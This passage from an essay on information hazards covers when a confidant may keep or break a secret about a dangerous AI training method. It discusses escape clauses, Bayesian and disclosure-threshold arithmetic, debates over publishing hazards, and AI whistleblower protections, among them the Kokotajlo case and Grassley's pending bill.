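A blogger who has written about his own privacy rules distinguishes between promising to keep a secret and making a reasonable effort to keep it, and he rarely promises. Promises are useful because people can rely on them and think less of anyone who breaks one. If everyone promises casually, most people will eventually break a promise, and others can choose whom to punish for it.

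By default he offers something weaker, which he explains with a number from epidemiology. He will try a little to make sure that each person who knows the secret tells, on average, fewer than one other person. If that average is *R*, the expected number of people who ever learn the secret, including him, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

If *R* is 0.8, this comes to five people. That is fine for most gossip, since people who ask for privacy often just don't want the news to spread widely. It's much too weak for Alice's method, because any of the other four could publish it.

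For anything more serious, the blogger recommends settling the terms first. Alice and Bob might choose these:

| Question | A possible answer for Alice's method |
|---|---|
| Whom may Bob tell? | Nobody, though he may admit that he is keeping a confidence |
| For how long? | One year, after which they discuss it again |
| Whom may he ask for advice? | Grace, if she accepts the same terms |
| When may he speak sooner? | If someone is already using the method dangerously, or if Alice misled him about it |

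The blogger almost always wants a confidant for a serious secret, because the consequences are hard to think through alone. He also prefers secrets with a time limit, since permanent ones pile up.

Bob should also be honest about how well he can keep a secret. One reader has a three-year-old who can read and sometimes asks about phrases on the screen. The reader tells people this, and also says they won't lie to protect a secret. If Bob is as open about his limits, Alice can decide whether to accept them. Another reader noted that "I'll try, but I can't promise" may sound cold to someone who has just blurted out something painful. But Alice isn't looking for comfort, and she needs to know how likely her method is to get out.

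### The people who had promised Dave silence

The blogger became wary of promising secrecy partly because of a man he calls Dave. After one long talk about Dave's worldview and worries, the blogger asked whether it was confidential. Dave sounded alarmed and said he would never have spoken so openly otherwise. Another time, Dave asked for a promise of secrecy in advance. The blogger agreed, and Dave told him some stories, including one about a person who had harmed themselves as a result of dealing with Dave.

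Several other people later had bad experiences with Dave, and it gradually became clear that he wasn't honest. They needed to compare notes to work out whether he was harmful. Dave had told some of them most of the same information without conditions, but it was still hard to discuss openly because others had promised to keep it secret.

Suppose people initially think there is a 5% chance that Dave is harming others, and each troubling story is three times as likely to occur if he is. Suppose also that the stories are independent. Someone who knows one story should raise their estimate to 14%. Four people who each know a different story, and compare them, should raise it to 81%. If two of the four have promised silence, the other two can only reach 32%. Four people can therefore each have a mild worry when together they have good reason to act.

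Dave's secrets weren't information hazards, but an originator could do the same thing with one. Suppose Alice tells Bob that nobody is using her method, and tells Frank that a company has paid her for it. If Bob and Frank both keep quiet, neither finds out that she lied.

### An escape clause

The blogger eventually revealed some of what Dave had told him when it seemed really important. He accepts that this made him less trustworthy in one way, but he thinks he would have been untrustworthy in another way if a manipulative person could use his promises to silence him.

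When he agrees to keep something confidential, he now adds that he may carefully share some of it if he comes to believe it is part of a manipulative pattern that is harming people. If the teller doesn't trust his judgment that far and the conversation is important, he might ask them to name about two confidants they both trust, from different social circles, who could help him decide.

Some of his readers worried about the people this would put off. One pointed out that priests and therapists can do real good by keeping secrets, even when their silence allows some short-term harm. Some people who want a strong guarantee of secrecy have done nothing wrong but fear that they have, including victims of abuse who have learned to blame themselves. But another reader knew of a victim who had escaped an abusive relationship and later got back in touch with the abuser. The abuser asked for secrecy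 on grounds of privacy, which prevented the victim's friends from stepping in.

Other readers thought the clause was too vague or too narrow. One reader wouldn't have known what the blogger meant by "manipulation". Another asked why he didn't reserve the right to use his own judgment about every secret. He now partly agrees, and thinks he should warn people that he might break a promise for reasons he hasn't foreseen. This warning is honest, but it wouldn't reassure Alice, because the deference rule is supposed to let her confide in Bob without having to trust his judgment about AI.

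An escape clause can also go wrong often even when recipients are careful. Suppose that 20 secrets out of 1,000 conceal serious harm, and recipients recognise half of these. If they wrongly suspect only 1% of the other 980, they will use the clause about 20 times, and about half of the tellers they expose will be innocent. The clause should therefore let Bob first consult someone like Grace, who may find an innocent explanation before he tells anyone else.

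Defining the exception by events that other people can check would also help. One reader suggested borrowing from the American Bar Association's model rules, which let a lawyer reveal a confidence to prevent a client from using the lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud that would badly damage someone's finances or property. By analogy, Bob could speak if Alice were using his silence to cheat investors. He and Grace could look for evidence of that, but they might never agree on whether Alice is manipulative.

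### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Honest tellers cause a different problem when they are wrong. Suppose Bob tests Alice's method and finds that it fails on large systems. He can tell Alice, but under Ruthenis's rule he can't publish a refutation. If she has told ten people and each takes two weeks to check the method, they will spend twenty weeks on a question one of them could have settled. Bob can reduce the waste by asking Alice to send his result to everyone she told. But that wouldn't reach people who heard about the method from someone else, and Alice may not want to tell everyone she was wrong.

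In 2023 a critic inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, described this problem across the movement's work on preventing catastrophic pandemics. The critic said newcomers couldn't easily learn which topics were too dangerous to discuss, because senior people disagreed and were reluctant to explain themselves, and that many newcomers deferred to them. One researcher complained that junior people fixated on a few approved ideas, and had often heard the question of whether they would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options.

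The critic used protective equipment to show why outsiders need the reasons. A powered respirator costs at least $500, so buying one for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost at least $40 billion before storage. Because respirators last about five years, that is about $8 billion a year. A government might sensibly pay that to prevent the collapse of civilisation, but not to prepare for an ordinary epidemic. To decide whether to buy them, it needs to know what kind of disease the advocates have in mind and whether respirators would stop it, but the advocates consider some of those details too dangerous to share.

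One of the critic's mentors said that advice given without full reasons was making other biosecurity experts suspicious of the movement. A professor who sympathised with the movement's aims couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem without discussing what the problem was.

This evidence is mostly anecdotal, and several of the people the critic quotes are anonymous. It doesn't show that openness would have been safer. A grantmaker in the field replied that fear of information hazards was only one reason for the lack of openness, along with the time it takes to write things up, relationships with donors, and public relations. If so, relaxing the rules about hazards would fix only part of the problem, and an outsider who hears "we can't discuss that" may not know whether the reason is an information hazard or a relationship with a donor.

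Under the deference rule, Bob should keep quiet but still think for himself. He can do this because he knows what the method is and can test it. The newcomers often didn't know what the danger was, so they had little to think about and deferred in their beliefs too. The teller should therefore give the reasons along with the warning whenever it's safe to do so. The critic also suggested a written manual on what is safe to discuss, a hotline for people who are unsure, and a closed, moderated forum.

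### Would a hazard be safer if everyone knew it?

MadHatter (2023), in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, goes much further and argues that recipients often have a duty to publish. MadHatter claims that nothing can be that dangerous if everyone knows how it works, and that a secret shared by several people will eventually get out and until then only gives them an advantage over everyone else. MadHatter concludes that anyone who knows a hazard, and strongly suspects that another person knows it too, should tell the government and then the public.

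The argument depends on MadHatter's claim that every dangerous process has a step that limits how fast people can do it, and that governments can regulate that step once they know about it. For example, many people know roughly how to make a bomb from fertiliser and fuel oil, but they also know to be suspicious when a local conspiracy theorist buys large amounts of both and tries to rent a van.

In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked about a recipe for a new pandemic virus that needs only widely available equipment, which would leave officials with nothing to control. He expected that if he took the recipe to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, officials would say they had been working on pandemic defences for decades and wouldn't finish soon, and would beg him not to publish. MadHatter first suggested waiting 90 days before publishing, as with software flaws,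 if officials refused to engage seriously, and then added "plus or minus a few decades".

Byrnes also distinguished two kinds of disclosure that the post had conflated. He strongly favours telling the public that some scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and why people should care, but he strongly opposes teaching millions of people to do it in their garages. Voters can demand better laboratory rules without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous.

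Alice's method is an awkward case for MadHatter, because training a large AI system does depend on something scarce. Suppose officials inspect anyone who buys more than 10,000 specialised chips. If the method cuts the number a developer needs by 90%, a company that would have bought 20,000 chips now needs only 2,000 and escapes inspection. Publishing the method would weaken the control that was supposed to make publication safe. The officials need to know that their limit is now too high, but Alice or Bob could tell them privately.

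A later review posted under *My Mental Model of Infohazards* gives a better argument for a similar conclusion. The reviewer divides hazards into those that society can do something about and those that will reliably cause a catastrophe whatever anyone does. If any of the second kind exist, the reviewer argues, humanity is already doomed, because secrets always get out. Since nobody can tell alone which kind they have found, the reviewer concludes that they should follow a responsible disclosure process. This argument underrates delay, because a hazard that nobody can defend against today may be manageable in twenty years. Keeping it secret until then can be worthwhile even if the secret eventually gets out.

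A commenter in *publishing alignment research and infohazards* doubts that private channels could keep out a determined government, and fears that in practice researchers would be sharing their hazards with only the most capable and dangerous organisations. The objection is serious if Alice mainly fears foreign intelligence services. It matters less if she fears careless companies that would read Bob's article but would never break into his email.

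Secrecy can also do the most damage to the people trying to prevent harm. Another commenter, who has spent much of a career around people who keep secrets, argued that a large organisation can spread a stolen idea internally very fast, while a loose community of researchers passes it around slowly and nervously. People also rarely change course without a clear explanation, so a researcher who can't explain the danger probably won't talk a company out of a terrible mistake.

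### The case for publishing much less

Leake thinks researchers should publish almost nothing about AI. She would have them ask whether an idea helps people make AI safe more than it helps them make it powerful, and she thinks the answer is nearly always no. She doesn't accept that an idea can be spread further because it is already public. If an idea is 85% of the way to being common knowledge, she would rather nobody pushed it to 87%. She also thinks labeling an idea dangerous doesn't help, because the label still directs people to something powerful.

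Leake applies this even to general warnings. She tentatively thinks that telling people AI is powerful does more harm by encouraging them to build it than good by scaring them. A single strong enough developer can cause a disaster, so the frightened people would have to stop every such developer.

This argument is now much weaker for the general warning, because the public already knows that AI is important. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from that month's American elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates. The argument still applies to specific warnings, such as an announcement that someone has found a way to cut training costs by 90%.

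Readers of Leake's post had other objections. One wrote that people can't do their best thinking under paranoid secrecy, and that researchers have to think about how AI works in order to make it safe. Another argued that she overestimates how easy it is to help AI developers by accident. In this reader's view, useful ideas are hard to come up with, most published papers make no real progress, and developers ignore untested suggestions because they already have too many and don't know which ones work.

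If that's right, Bob does little harm by mentioning a vague, untested idea, and much more by publishing an experiment that shows it works. Alice would also have a reason to test her method, since she may be keeping everyone quiet about something useless. But she should test it privately, because a positive result would be more dangerous than the idea alone.

### When Bob may warn people against Alice's wishes

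Bok wrote a book on lying before *Secrets*, her book on concealment. According to Kirkus Reviews' *SECRETS*, she treated lying as wrong unless something justifies it, but she thought secrecy was ambiguous from the start, because it "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". So Bob has to ask what his silence is achieving, because both silence and disclosure may need defending.

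Silence achieves much less once someone is using the method to do harm. That person already has the method, so Bob is mainly keeping it from the people who could defend themselves, as in Bellovin's case. But Bob needs good evidence that this is happening. A rival company that suddenly trains a system cheaply may have found a different method, and a public accusation could lead other companies to look for Alice's.

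Urgency can also justify a warning. If Bob learns that a company will start a dangerous training run tomorrow and he can't reach Alice, he doesn't have time to persuade her. Therapists face a version of this problem. In the Tarasoff case, a patient told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the patient briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In 1976, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her.

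Bob's position is harder than the psychologist's in one respect, because he can easily make things worse if his warning includes the method. The psychologist could have warned the woman without putting anyone else in danger, since knowing about a threat doesn't help a stranger carry it out. Bob should describe the danger and what people can do about it, and give technical details only to those who can't act without them.

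Bob may also have grounds to speak if Alice is hiding the method for gain. Suppose she tells him that it's too dangerous to discuss, and he then discovers that she is using it at her own company. Her behaviour suggests that she is protecting an advantage, and if she is using her veto to keep the method from rivals, the veto is no longer justified. But a valuable method can also be dangerous, so Bob still has a reason not to publish it. Alice may now be the person most likely to cause the harm she warned him about, so he should take the matter to someone who can investigate her.

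### Telling an official and telling everyone

Let *q* be the chance that someone is already using the method dangerously. If they are, a warning does an amount of good *B*. If they aren't, the warning does harm *C* if it leaks, which has probability *l*. Bob should give the warning if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*lC*, which means that

*q* > *lC* / (*B* + *lC*).

The table shows how sure Bob has to be before he speaks, assuming each person he tells independently has a 2% chance of leaking the information.

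| Whom Bob tells | If a leak does as much harm as a useful warning does good | If a leak does ten times as much harm |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 2% | 17% |
| Ten defenders | 15% | 65% |
| Everyone | 50% | 91% |

If a leak would be ten times as bad and Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is already using the method, he should tell one official and nobody else. This calculation assumes that each kind of warning would do equal good, which is often false because one official may ignore him, while ten defenders could start work at once. The calculation also assumes that the official won't misuse the method. Bob can first ask whether the agency has anyone who handles such reports, without saying what his report is about.

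Even a careful public warning reveals something about the hazard. The commenter with long experience of secrecy gave an example from computer security, where people may be told publicly to block a certain kind of traffic without being told why. Attackers then know where to look, so withholding the reason might work for a couple of weeks but almost never for much longer. Bob should therefore issue a public warning only if people can protect themselves quickly, or if he has warned the officials and defenders and they have done nothing.

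### Protection for people who warn

Bob may learn about the method through Alice's job at an AI company, and one of them may want to report how the company is using it. Bok (1980) says in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* that people who publicly expose wrongdoing in their own organisations face a choice between public and private good. With an information hazard, there is a public good on both sides, because the public may need a warning and also need the details to stay secret.

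Researchers can still risk a lot of money to stay free to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June of that year, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

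Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage other employees whether or not the dismissal was retaliation, because almost nobody could prove that it was.

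A bill before the US Congress would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a company's violations of federal law, its failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. The public safety provision matters most for hazards, since the danger wouldn't have to be illegal.

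Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one doesn't pass by early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that the party seems eager to investigate AI companies but hasn't settled how it will handle AI policy.

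The bill would cover Alice if she reported her employer, but not Bob if he had never worked for the company. The company might still sue him for revealing its trade secrets.
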